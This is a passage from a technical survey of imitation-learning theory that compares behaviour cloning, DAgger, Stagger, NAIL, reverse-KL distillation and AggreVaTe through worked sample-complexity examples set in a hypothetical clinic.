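When the expert is deterministic and its policy belongs to Π, a method called exponential weights makes it simple to work out how many labels bring the error rate down to ε. The learner starts by giving every policy in Π the same weight. In each state, it chooses a treatment with probability equal to the share of the total weight on policies that recommend that treatment. After seeing the expert's label, it deletes every policy that recommended a different treatment.

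Let p_i be the probability that the learner would have chosen the expert's treatment at the i-th label. That label multiplies the total weight by p_i. Since the learner never deletes the expert's policy, the product of the p_i is at least 1/|Π|, so the sum of ln(1/p_i) is at most ln|Π|. The chance of an error, 1 − p_i, is at most ln(1/p_i). The chances of error over n labels therefore sum to at most ln|Π|, and the average error rate is at most ln|Π|/n.

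In the version of DAgger that Foster and colleagues analyse, the learner runs this procedure separately for each of the H decisions and receives one label per decision in every episode. After n episodes, it picks one of its n successive policies at random. The average error rate at each decision is of order log|Π|/n, so the lemma gives a loss of order

μH log|Π|/n.

### Whether interaction saves demonstrations

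This bound no longer shows a clear advantage over cloning, because the log-loss analysis in the previous section reduced cloning's bound to R log|Π|/n. In the long clinic, where R is 20, both methods need about 4,600 episodes if mistakes are recoverable (μ = 1), with constants set to one for illustration.

No interactive method can improve on this for every policy class, because the H/n lower bound of Foster and colleagues also applies to learners that can query the expert, even when μ is 1. Suppose, for example, that one patient in n has a disease that lasts through all 20 decisions whatever the treatment, and that the only two candidate policies differ just in how they treat it. Each wrong treatment loses one point. With probability of about 1/e, none of the n patients the learner sees has the disease, and the learner has to guess between the policies. A wrong guess loses 20 points for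 one patient in n. Querying the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't make a patient with the disease appear.

Interaction does save episodes if the expert follows a separate rule at each decision. Then log|Π| is the sum of 20 terms, one for each decision. Cloning's bound multiplies this sum by R, while DAgger's multiplies it by μ. With μ = 1, the clinic would need about 92,000 episodes for cloning and 4,600 for DAgger. But Foster and colleagues point out that virtually all empirical work on imitation learning shares parameters across decisions, so this advantage rarely applies in practice.

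The other way to find an advantage is to count labels instead of episodes. Li and Zhang propose an algorithm called Stagger, which runs the current policy for one episode, picks one of the visited states at random, asks for a label only there and updates the policy at once. After N labels, its loss is at most

μH(log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ))/N

with probability at least 1 − δ. This resembles DAgger's bound, but N counts single labels, while n counts episodes with 20 labels each. When the expert labels a whole episode, the learner can't use her first answer to decide where to ask for the second. Li and Zhang attribute an extra factor of H to this delay.

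The table shows how many labelled decisions the bounds require for a total loss of 1, with constants set to one and δ left out for illustration.

| Expert's rule | μ | Cloning | DAgger | Stagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every decision | 1 | 92,000 | 92,000 | 4,600 |
| Same at every decision | 20 | 92,000 | 1.8 million | 92,000 |
| Separate for each decision | 1 | 1.8 million | 92,000 | 92,000 |
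| Separate for each decision | 20 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

DAgger's high figure in the second row is specific to this analysis, since Li and Zhang also give a version of DAgger that matches cloning without any assumption about recovery.

If a label on request costs C times as much as a recorded decision, Stagger has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. For the blood-pressure clinic, the break-even price of a label is 20 times that of a recorded decision. It drops to 4 times if a mistake can lose up to 5 points. If mistakes are permanent, Stagger has no advantage at any price.

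Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 decisions. Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier ones. The actions were continuous, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the experts were trained networks that could answer in any state. A human expert, such as a doctor, may find it harder to judge a case in the middle of someone else's treatment.

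### Starting from existing files

Most clinics already have recorded episodes that a learner can use. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm Stagger, first deletes every policy that contradicts these episodes and then runs Stagger on the rest. Its loss is at most on the order of the smaller of two bounds. The first is Stagger's bound with |Π| replaced by the number of policies that remain. The second is close to cloning's bound, but its class size also counts policies that combine different rules at different decisions. For a clinic with one shared rule, this could make the second bound up to 20 times larger. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove the difference.

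In some problems, the combination needs far less expert input than either source alone. Li and Zhang give an example with a driver on the edge of a cliff, which can easily be restated with patients in a clinic. Most patients are in one of many stable conditions, where the right treatment usually keeps them stable and a wrong one kills them. Occasionally a stable patient develops one of many complications. The right treatment cures it, while a wrong one leads to a single chronic condition that only one specific treatment can cure.

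The expert never makes a mistake, so her files contain no chronic patients. Any error by a cloned policy therefore leaves the patient chronically ill, and the policy must know how to treat nearly every complication. Stagger alone starts with policies that kill most patients before they develop a complication. Warm Stagger learns the stable conditions from the files, reaches the chronic condition by making a mistake, and asks the expert how to cure it. Knowing the cure makes up for whatever the learner doesn't know about the complications. With S conditions, Warm Stagger's total cost is of order S + C, while cloning can still perform badly at a cost of order HS and Stagger at a cost of order HSC.

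In a simulation of a similar problem with 200 stable conditions, cloning performed poorly even when its data covered 80% of the complications. Warm Stagger clearly beat both alternatives when it started with 800 recorded decisions. When it started with only 200 recorded decisions, it still had to explore the stable conditions first.

### Policies too complex to copy

All the guarantees so far assume that Π contains the expert's policy, so some policy in Π has to reproduce even her habits that make no difference to patients.

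Foster and colleagues give an example with two decisions. The expert's first choice is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but the second decision can correct any bad first choice. An offline learner restricted to policies in Π needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log|Π|, while DAgger needs only a few episodes because it learns the correction without learning the pattern.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general algorithm called OVI. The performance difference lemma implies that departing from the expert matters only as much as it changes Q, her long-run value. OVI therefore assumes only that a known class of candidate functions contains Q, and it never observes a reward or a value. It learns the decisions from first to last. For each one, it brings patients to that point with the policy it has already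 learned and collects the expert's choices there. It then looks for a rule whose term in the lemma is small whichever candidate is the true Q.

The number of labels the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, however complicated the expert's policy is. By contrast, Viano and colleagues prove that if an offline learner knows only that the candidates include Q, the number of demonstrations it needs must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class.

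OVI's proven bound is far too high to help with planning because it grows with H⁵, 1/ε⁴ and the fourth power of the largest total reward. With 1,000 candidate functions and the constant set to one for illustration, the bound for the long clinic is about 8 trillion labels. In experiments on simulated control tasks with ten rounds of expert queries, however, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, and its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

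### Experts who make mistakes

So far, the learner's goal has been to match whatever the expert does. But an expert may sometimes make a mistake, and the clinic would rather have a learner that treats patients as she would without these mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study this goal with a simple noise model. At each decision, the expert follows her clean policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν:

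π*_η(a|s) = (1 − η)π*(a|s) + ην(a|s).

In a recorded demonstration, the patient actually receives the wrong treatment, and all later decisions concern the resulting condition. If η is 0.1, an episode of 20 decisions has a 12% chance of containing no mistakes, and an episode of 200 decisions has a chance of 7 in 10 billion. If one mistake takes the patient off the normal course for good, only episodes without mistakes show what the expert does near the end of that course.

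Sriraman and colleagues first assume that the learner knows η and ν exactly, and adapt log-loss cloning to take the noise into account. After n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's episodes and those of the clean expert is at most of order

(1 + ηκ)(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The constant κ depends on the noise and equals 1 for deterministic policies. At η = 0.1, the factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) is about 10 for 20 decisions and about 1.75 billion for 200. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that every offline algorithm needs exponentially many demonstrations in the worst case, even with a deterministic expert and known noise. The problem is mild if mistakes are much rarer than one per episode. At η = 0.01, for example, the factor for 20 decisions is 1.25.

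Interaction removes the exponential factor because a mistake in a label doesn't affect the patient. The learner can follow the normal course to its end and ask the expert there, and her answer is correct with probability at least 1 − η. Suppose the learner compares the expert's noisy labels with those a noisy version of its own policy would give on the same patients. If the squared distance between the two is D², the squared distance between the clean policies is at most of order (1 + ηκ)D²/(1 − η)². At η = 0.1 and κ = 1, the factor multiplying D² is about 1.4, regardless of episode length.

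This result depends on a *domination* condition. For any action a that either of two policies π and π′ might take, the noise must satisfy

ν(a|s) ≤ κ(π(a|s) + π′(a|s)).

The condition excludes noise that hides rare choices. Suppose one candidate never gives treatment 7, another gives it to 1% of patients, and every mistake also produces treatment 7. Without noise, the squared distance between the candidates is about 0.01. With η = 0.1, treatment 7 appears in 10% of the labels under the first candidate and 10.9% under the second, so the squared distance falls to about 0.0002. In this example κ is 100, and telling the candidates apart takes nearly 50 times as many labels as it would without noise. Without domination, the bound on the squared distance becomes √H·D/(1 − η), and Sriraman and colleagues prove that the factor √H is necessary.

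Their algorithm NAIL applies exponential weights to noisy labels. In each round, it treats a patient with the current weighted mixture of policies and asks the noisy expert for a label at every decision. It can't delete a policy after one disagreement, since the label may be wrong, so it reduces the weight of policies under which the labels were improbable. To bring the expected squared distance down to ε, it needs on the order of

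H² log|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds, and it doesn't need the domination condition. The matching lower bound grows like H instead of H², so part of the cost may come from the algorithm or its analysis. With domination, a different method removes H completely, but its cost is proportional to |Π| itself, which is 10^100 in the clinic.

A learner that doesn't know the noise can't always tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. Sriraman and colleagues solve this problem for deterministic experts. If η is at most α and the noise gives no action a probability above ρ, each label is the correct treatment with probability at least 1 − α and any other given treatment with probability at most αρ. The correct treatment is then the most likely label whenever α(1 + ρ) is below 1. A variant called NAILGUN uses this gap in probability and needs on the order of log|Π| / (ε(1 − α(1 + ρ))²) rounds, regardless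 of the horizon.

The next table applies these bounds to a deterministic expert with one shared rule, 10% mistakes spread evenly over the ten treatments, and a tolerated loss of 0.05 per decision. It sets constants to one for illustration and omits δ.

| Method | Episodes, 20 decisions | Episodes, 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning an expert without mistakes | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Cloning the noisy expert | 51,000 | 8.9 trillion |
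| NAIL | 45 million | 4.5 billion |
| NAILGUN | 5,800 | 5,800 |

For the 20-decision clinic, NAIL's guarantee is much worse than cloning's. It becomes better only at about 120 decisions, when the exponential factor overtakes H². NAILGUN's bound is lower at both lengths, but it requires a deterministic expert.

### Tests with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models, where the expert is a teacher model and each action is a token (a word or part of a word). They compared cloning with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes text and the teacher evaluates it token by token. Their practical version of NAIL is a form of on-policy distillation trained by ordinary gradient descent. It differs from the standard method mainly in that the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling at random.

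In the first task, a small model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. The noisy teacher had a 0.2 probability of replacing each token with a random one, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. This is harsher than the noise in the theorems. Even if the solution had one token per number, only about one demonstration in 1,000 would be free of errors. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and cloning learned fastest, as the theory predicts. With the noisy teacher, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard distillation learned nothing even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Random sampling probably hurt the standard method, since one wrong token from the student makes all the teacher's later advice useless.

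The second task was GSM-8K, a set of math word problems, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 270 million. The researchers made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. The teacher solved 59.89% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. With the clean teacher, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning. This differs from the addition task, perhaps because the smaller student couldn't represent the teacher's policy. With the noisy teacher, only one version of NAIL made progress, while cloning and standard distillation stayed at zero.

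A student can learn from a teacher that never solves a problem, because raising the teacher's temperature doesn't change which token is most probable at each step of a correct solution. The teacher fails when it samples a whole solution, since random errors along the way almost always ruin the answer.

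## The expert's probabilities over actions

A language model computes a probability for every possible token before it picks one, so a developer who uses it as a teacher can often collect these probabilities as well as the tokens it picks. Suppose the clinic's expert also chooses partly at random, giving treatment 4 to 70% of the patients of one type and treatment 7 to the other 30%. After each visit, she could report only the treatment she gave, that treatment and its probability, or the probabilities of all ten treatments.

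The two richer reports mostly come from programs. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) gives examples from the language models of the time. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4 returned only the generated text, while an earlier interface for GPT-3 also returned the probability of each generated token. For GPT-2, whose weights were public, anyone could compute the whole distribution. A doctor rarely has such numbers. She can state a belief, but if she says 70% and gives the treatment 60% of the time, a learner that uses her figure will have an estimate ten percentage points too high, however many reports it collects. The theorems below assume that the reported probabilities are exact.

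### Three rates

Zhao and Zhu measure error by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of |π̂(a|s) − π*(a|s)| over all treatments, averaged over patients. In the one-decision clinic, this is the largest possible loss under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. It is stricter than the average loss under one fixed reward function, where a learner's random errors can cancel over many samples.

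If the expert reports only her treatments, the learner has to estimate her probabilities from how often she chooses each one. Each patient type appears about n/|S| times in n visits, and estimating |A| probabilities from m observations leaves an error of order √(|A|/m). Substituting m = n/|S| gives √(|S||A|/n). No method can do better in the worst case, because the expert might slightly prefer one treatment to another for every type. After 400,000 visits to an expert who chooses almost evenly, each of the 1,000 combinations of patient type and treatment has come up about 400 times. Chance typically moves such a count by 20, which is enough to hide a 5% difference.

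If the expert also reports the probability with which she chose the treatment she gave, the learner knows that probability exactly after a single visit. It can then err only on treatments it has never seen her give to that patient type. As with missing patient types in cloning, each combination of type and treatment adds less than 1/(en) to the expected error, so the total is at most |S||A|/(en). Zhao and Zhu prove that the order |S||A|/n is the best possible. In their hardest case, the expert gives nearly all patients one standard treatment, and the other treatments are paired. For each patient type, she uses only one treatment from each pair, about once in n visits. The probability that this treatment never appears in the data is about 1/e, and the learner then can't tell which of the two she uses.

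If the expert reports all ten probabilities, the learner knows her probabilities for a patient type after one visit. Only types that never appeared cause errors, so the error rate is |S|/n, the same as for an expert who always makes the same choice for a given type.

The table applies these results to a total variation error of 0.05. The third column sets the constants to one for illustration. The last column relies on the clinic's patient types being equally common. The first figure in that column is for an expert who chooses evenly among the ten treatments, which makes frequencies hardest to estimate. The second comes from the bound |S||A|/(en).

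| Report | Best rate | Visits, from the rate | Visits, calculated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | √(\|S\|\|A\|/n) | 400,000 | about 57,000 |
| Treatment and its probability | \|S\|\|A\|/n | 20,000 | at most 7,400 |
| All ten probabilities | \|S\|/n | 2,000 | 299 |

The full distribution looks even better in the last column, because the worst case that gives |S|/n requires patient types that appear only about once in n visits. Zhao and Zhu point out that when every type has a fixed minimum frequency, the error of a learner with full distributions shrinks exponentially as n grows.

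The advantage is much smaller for an expert who rarely varies her choice. For treatment-only reports, Zhao and Zhu also prove an average error of order √(ξ|S||A|/n) + |S|/n, where ξ is twice the probability that the expert departs from her usual treatment, taken for the patient type where that probability is largest. If that probability is 1%, ξ is 0.02 and the clinic needs about 11,700 visits instead of 400,000, again with constants set to one. At ξ = 0 only the |S|/n term remains, and reporting probabilities gives no advantage.

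### Using the probabilities correctly

A learner can waste this information by choosing the wrong loss function. When the full distribution is available, the usual choice is cross-entropy, which weights log π(a|s) by the expert's probability for each treatment and adds up over all ten. If the learner knows only the probability of the treatment given, it might seem natural to keep the one term it can compute and minimise

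−Σ π*(a_i|s_i) log π(a_i|s_i).

But this counts the expert's preference twice, since she already gives her preferred treatments more often. More data doesn't correct this, because the learned probabilities converge to values proportional to the squares of hers. If she chooses between two treatments 70% to 30%, the learner ends up choosing between them about 84% to 16%.

Zhao and Zhu instead minimise the squared difference between log π(a_i|s_i) and log π*(a_i|s_i), which makes the learner match each reported probability exactly. In their simulations with 100 inputs and 25 labels, the learner converged to the expert's distribution with the squared loss but never with the weighted cross-entropy. On problems designed to be as hard as possible for each type of report, the errors shrank at the predicted rates of 1/√n, 1/n and 1/n.

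### When the learner cannot match the expert

So far, the learner could represent any set of probabilities. A small language model that learns from a large one often can't, and the problem is then *misspecified*, the opposite of realizable. The learner should do nearly as well as the best policy in its class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study guarantees of the form

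D²(π̂, π*) ≤ C · min D²(π, π*) + statistical error,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between whole episodes and the minimum is over all policies in Π. The statistical error disappears with more data, but the factor C does not. Suppose the best policy in the long clinic's class has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert. With C = 1, the guaranteed loss approaches 0.2 of the 20 points. With C = 20, it is about 0.9, nearly all that the clinic tolerates.

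Log-loss cloning can have an infinite C. Suppose a policy copies the expert perfectly except for one patient in 1,000, for whom it gives her treatment zero probability. Once such a patient appears in the files, the policy's log loss is infinite, and cloning ranks it below any mediocre policy that gives every treatment some probability. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C is at most of order H log W/δ, where δ is the failure probability, if the expert's probability for an action is never more than W times that of any policy in the class.

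The expert's probability for the action she took removes the need for this condition. The learner can maximise the sum of

log((1 − λ)π(a|s) + λπ*(a|s))

with a tiny λ of 1/(H²n). A policy that gives the expert's action no probability then scores only log(1/λ) below the expert at that decision. For 20 decisions and 4,600 demonstrations, this is about 14, so a few unusual patients can no longer outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. In the bound, log(Hn) replaces log W. The factor 1/δ also disappears if the learner trains on several separate parts of the data and uses the remaining data to choose among the resulting policies.

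Even the expert's full distribution doesn't remove a factor of order H for methods that fit one decision at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for learners that know the expert's policy exactly and so have no statistical error. The learner must commit to its rule for early decisions before considering later ones, which can rule out the policy that would match the expert best over the whole episode. But the proof relies on a class with a separate rule for each decision, and the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2^−H, so the theorem doesn't establish that the loss is large in absolute terms.

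The ρ-estimator avoids the factor H and reduces C to a constant, using only ordinary demonstrations. It compares policies in pairs by the probability each gives to a whole episode, and turns each comparison into a score between −1 and 1, so no single episode can dominate the result. The learner chooses the policy that does best against its strongest rival. Finding that policy is easy with a handful of policies but impractical with 10^100. For a simplified language model with fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, C must grow roughly like some power of H for any efficient algorithm.

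### Forward and reverse KL

A learner that can't copy everything also has to choose which mistakes to avoid. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)),

and it depends on their order. *Forward KL* puts the expert first and penalises a learner that neglects something she does. *Reverse KL* puts the learner first and penalises it for doing things that she rarely does.

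Suppose the expert gives treatments 4 and 7 to 49% of patients each and divides the other 2% evenly among the remaining eight treatments. The learner can choose only between a policy that always gives treatment 4 and one that picks uniformly at random from all ten. Forward KL is infinite for the first policy and 1.48 for the second, so a learner minimising it chooses the random policy, which gives 80% of patients a treatment the expert almost never uses. Reverse KL is 0.71 for the first and 2.63 for the second, so minimising it leads the learner to always give treatment 4.

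Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, determine how many episodes a learner needs to make reverse KL small over whole episodes. They vary who acts in the episodes, the learner or the expert, and whether the expert reports all her probabilities at each state or only the probability of the action taken there. After T episodes, the guarantees have the form

KL(π̂‖π*) ≤ C_app · min KL(π‖π*) + C_est · log(|Π|/δ)/T.

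C_app determines how much error results when the class doesn't contain the expert, and C_est determines how much data the learner needs. The next table omits constants. B and B∞ measure how far the policies in the class can differ from the expert, as explained below, and m is the smallest of |A|, |Π| and e^B∞.

| Who acts | Expert reports | C_app | C_est |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner or expert | All probabilities | B | B |
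| Expert | Probability of the action taken | B∞ | B∞ |
| Learner | Probability of the action taken | Not determined | At least B∞ · m/log(em) |

With full distributions, these factors have the same order whether the learner or the expert acts, but the usual training objectives don't achieve them. DAgger and common forms of distillation judge every candidate policy on the states that earlier policies reached. Liu and colleagues construct a two-decision problem in which a bad policy often leads to a state that the good policy handles poorly but almost never reaches itself. The good policy therefore looks worse on the bad policy's episodes. The learner still returns the bad policy with probability at least 1/4 after on the order of B³ episodes.

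The algorithm gives less weight to states that a candidate would reach less often than the policy that acted, and caps each candidate's total loss per episode at 1. When the expert acts, the cap alone is enough. Without the cap, C_app can grow almost as fast as B². The algorithm for learners that act themselves keeps a separate weight for every policy in Π, so it serves as a proof of what is possible but is impractical for training a large model.

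### Why it matters who picks the action

The last row of the table describes a common form of on-policy distillation, in which the teacher reports only its probability for each token the student chose. This causes a problem even in a single decision. Suppose the learner knows that the expert gives one of the ten treatments to 90% of patients and each of the other nine to about 1.1%, but not which treatment she favours.

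If the expert acts, her first choice is the favoured treatment with probability 0.9, and the 90% she reports confirms that it is the favourite. The learner needs about 1.1 visits on average. If the learner picks a treatment and asks for its probability, the answer is 1.1% unless the treatment is the favourite. Each 1.1% answer rules out only one treatment, so the learner needs 5.4 questions on average. With 1,000 treatments and a favourite that still has 90%, the learner needs about 500 questions, but still only about 1.1 visits if the expert acts. A report of the full distribution would identify the favourite in one visit, whoever acts.

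Liu and colleagues combine many such puzzles, one per patient type, to prove the lower bound in the table. |A| and |Π| appear in m because the number of wrong guesses can't exceed the number of treatments or candidate policies. The term e^B∞ limits how much more probable the favourite can be than the others. If there are far more than e^B∞ treatments, the expert rarely picks even the favourite, so missing it matters little. In the example, m/log(em) is about 3 for ten treatments and 126 for 1,000. The proof uses a single decision and a class that contains the expert, so neither compounding errors nor a poor class can explain the extra difficulty.

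The result applies to a learner that starts with no information about what the expert prefers. A pretrained student usually gives the teacher's most probable tokens a reasonable probability from the start, so it would find them much sooner than in the worst case.

The expert's own choices also give the learner little information about what she avoids. Suppose she gives almost everyone treatment 1, gives treatment 7 to one patient in 400, and gives treatment 9 with a probability that is practically zero. One candidate matches her probabilities, and another swaps those of treatments 7 and 9. Most sets of 100 files contain neither treatment, so the learner has to guess between the candidates. The wrong candidate can have a large reverse KL, because it sometimes gives a treatment that the expert would practically never give. Reports of her full distribution would immediately show which candidate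 is right.

### Where the horizon enters

The guarantee for the expert's own episodes with single probabilities therefore needs a condition that excludes such extremes. Liu and colleagues require that, for every policy π in Π and every possible episode τ,

P^π(τ) ≤ e^B∞ · P^π*(τ),

where P^π(τ) is the probability of the episode under π. For full distributions, a weaker condition is enough. Let K be the sum, over the decisions in an episode, of the reverse KL between the candidate's and the expert's probabilities. On the candidate's own episodes, the average of K² must be at most B times the average of K. This allows a few episodes with a very large K, provided that they are rare enough. The first condition implies the second with B = 4(B∞ + 1).

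The horizon H doesn't appear in the table, but B and B∞ can depend on it. If a candidate's probability for a treatment can be up to twice the expert's at every decision, its probability for an episode of 20 decisions can be 2^20 times hers, or about a million times. B∞ is then 20 ln 2, or about 14. For 200 decisions it is about 139, and the bound requires ten times as many episodes. Liu and colleagues warn that their guarantees may depend on the horizon.

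The condition on B∞ also excludes the deterministic experts from the earlier sections. If the expert never gives treatment 7 to one type of patient and some candidate in Π does, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound for log-loss cloning still applies to such an expert if Π contains her policy, and it doesn't use reported probabilities.

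## The long-run value of each action

An expert's probabilities show which treatments she prefers, but not how much harm the others would do. She might give two treatments to 1% of patients each, even though one would lower a patient's score by half a point and the other would destroy the patient's kidneys. A value report gives the learner Q, the long-run value of a treatment if the expert makes every later decision. A learner with these reports can use Q directly, whereas OVI, the algorithm of Viano and colleagues, has to work without it.

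The expert can state a value from her own judgement, or demonstrate it by taking over after the treatment while someone adds up the rewards that follow. In many applications the expert is a program with information the learner won't have later, such as the correct analysis of a sentence. Such a program can often compute values quickly.

### How AggreVaTe works

The standard method for learning from values is AggreVaTe, short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate", which Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, present as an extension of DAgger. In the long clinic, it collects data as follows:

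1. Draw one of the 20 decisions at random, say the seventh.
2. Let the current policy treat a new patient for the first six decisions. In the first round, the expert does this instead.
3. At the seventh decision, try some treatment, for instance one picked at random.
4. Let the expert make the remaining 13 decisions, and record the total reward from the seventh decision onwards.
5. Add the patient's condition, the decision number, the treatment and the total to the data from all earlier rounds.

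As in DAgger, after each batch of episodes the learner trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and the developer keeps the best policy.

A simple way to train the policy is to fit a function that predicts the total from the condition and the treatment, then choose the treatment with the highest prediction. If the expert reports the values of all ten treatments, the learner can instead search Π for the policy whose choices have the highest total value. A mistake that loses 10 points then counts as much as 100 mistakes that lose 0.1 points each.

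DAgger is the special case in which every mistake loses the same amount of value. Suppose we replace the clinic's rewards with a score of 1 whenever a treatment matches the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. After a mismatch, the expert takes over and matches herself at every later decision, so each mistake lowers the total by exactly one point. Maximising value then means minimising disagreements, as DAgger does. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) derives DAgger from AggreVaTe in this way, using the distance between the learner's action and the expert's as the loss.

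Collecting measured values takes more episodes than collecting the same number of action labels, because AggreVaTe gets one value from an episode while DAgger gets 20 labels. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest starting with DAgger and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result.

### Fewest mistakes or least harm

Values are most useful when no policy in Π can copy the expert everywhere. Suppose the clinic's expert runs a blood test before the first decision and the learner can't see the result. She gives treatment 4 to the 90% of patients with healthy kidneys and treatment 7 to the 10% with weak kidneys, and all of them earn the full 20 points. Treatment 7 would lower a healthy patient's total by half a point, while treatment 4 would destroy weak kidneys and lose the patient all 20 points. The learner can copy the expert at the other 19 decisions, but at the first it has to give every patient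 the same treatment.

A learner that always gives treatment 4 disagrees with the expert on 10% of patients and loses 2 points on average, twice what the clinic tolerates. One that always gives treatment 7 disagrees on 90% of patients but loses only 0.45 points on average. A learner that minimizes disagreements will choose treatment 4, however many action reports it collects. With value reports, the learner finds that treatment 4 is worth 18 points on average and treatment 7 is worth 19.55, so it chooses treatment 7.

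Counting mistakes can favour a policy that makes one disastrous mistake over one that makes several minor ones. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. In the clinic, a policy might destroy a patient's kidneys at the first of 20 decisions and then agree with the expert about the same palliative treatment at the other 19, for an error rate of 5%. DAgger would rank it above a policy that wastes three of the 20 visits without lasting harm, which has an error rate of 15%.

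### What AggreVaTe guarantees

Let π̂ be the best of the policies that AggreVaTe produces in N rounds. With enough data in each round, Ross and Bagnell prove that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ H(ε_class + ε_regret),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N and accounts for early rounds in which the expert makes some of the learner's decisions. Here ε_class is the average loss in Q per decision of the best single policy in Π, measured on the states that the learner reached during training. The other term, ε_regret, is how much more the learner's successive policies lost on those states than that single policy. It tends to zero for standard online methods such as exponential weights.

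The proof uses the performance difference lemma, by which each policy's total loss is H times its average loss in Q on its own patients. Averaging over the rounds gives H(ε_class + ε_regret), and the best policy is at least as good as the average. In the blood test example, always giving treatment 7 loses 0.45 points at one decision in 20, so ε_class is at most 0.0225 and the bound on total loss approaches 0.45 as ε_regret shrinks.

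Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, works out how many episodes are enough if Π contains the expert's policy and the expert gives exact values for all the treatments at one state per episode. For total rewards of up to R, the number is of order

H²R² log(|Π|/δ)/ε².

With the constant set to one and δ left out for illustration, the long clinic needs 37 million episodes. But only the differences in value between treatments for the same patient affect the choice. If these never exceed 1 point, the proof can use 1 in place of R, and the clinic needs about 92,000 episodes. This is still far more than the 4,600 action labels in Stagger's bound for the same clinic. Judging by these guarantees, a clinic whose policies can copy the expert has little reason to collect values instead of action labels.

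### Doing better than the expert

Ross and Bagnell measure ε_class against the best treatment in each state, whereas Cheng and Boots measure it against the expert's own choices and point out that it can then be negative. It is negative if some policy in Π would do better than the expert on the states reached in training. In that case, the guarantee implies that the learner outperforms the expert once ε_regret is small enough.

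Suppose the expert always prescribes a familiar drug, but at any visit another drug would be worth 0.1 points more if she made all the later decisions. By the performance difference lemma, a learner that prescribes the other drug at all 20 visits scores 2 points more than she does. DAgger can't guarantee such a gain, because the expert already has a perfect score in its artificial problem and ε_class can't fall below zero.

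The improvement is limited because each value is calculated as if the expert will make all later decisions. Suppose a drug works only when a patient takes it at two visits in a row, but the expert would always switch back after one. The drug's value is then low, and the learner has no reason to use it. Cheng and Boots therefore describe AggreVaTe as one approximate step of policy iteration, a method that repeatedly evaluates a policy and then improves it.

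How the clinic obtains the values also matters. A doctor who states them from her own judgement will probably rank her usual treatment first. Values measured from outcomes can reveal a better treatment that she doesn't know about.

In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) tested a version of the method that trains neural networks by gradient descent. The experts were also trained networks, so they were imperfect. The learner beat its expert by 25% at balancing a pole on a cart, by 5.8% at swinging up a two-part pendulum and by 5.4% at making a simulated figure walk. In a hopping task it reached 97% of the expert's performance. These figures are for the best policy found during training, which is also the policy the theory covers.

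In another experiment, networks learned to work out the structure of handwritten algebra from an expert computed from the correct answers. A network trained on action values scored 0.924 out of 1, compared with 0.813 for the same kind of network trained to copy the expert's actions. Both scores have a margin of about 0.1, so the difference is only suggestive.

### When the expert's values mislead

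An action's long-run value can depend on whether the expert or the learner makes the later decisions. Suppose an intensive drug regimen needs constant adjustment and is worth 19 points when the expert manages it, compared with 16 for a standard regimen. No policy in Π can make the adjustments, so patients score only 5 points when the learner manages the intensive regimen. AggreVaTe would still start it, because its data record what happens when the expert takes over. The guarantee remains true, but ε_class is large. Ross and Bagnell describe the same problem with a driver who takes a narrow road between cliffs when a longer, safer road is available.

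Their alternative, NRPI, reverses the roles. The expert treats the patient up to a randomly chosen decision, and the learner's current policy finishes the episode, so the recorded total reflects what the learner can achieve. But NRPI is guaranteed to match a good policy in Π only if the patients treated under that policy resemble those treated by the expert. Here, the expert never puts anyone on the standard regimen, so the learner gets no practice with it.

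Cheng and Boots show that the expert's ability to repair mistakes can also make training unstable. In their example, restated for the clinic, a policy has to give the same dose at two visits. The first dose puts the patient in a condition equal to ten times the dose, and the cost is the squared difference between this condition and the second dose, so the ideal dose is zero. The expert can vary the dose and would match the second one to whatever condition she found, so her values assign no cost to any first dose. AggreVaTe therefore sets each new policy's dose to the average of the second-visit conditions seen so far. Starting from a dose of 1, it moves to 10, then 55, then 220.

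If the multiplier is below one instead of ten, the doses shrink towards zero. The developer therefore can't assume that the last policy is the best one, and needs extra validation data to find the best. However, Cheng and Boots show that regularization, which discourages large changes in the policy, can make the last policy reliable.

### Values from a single episode

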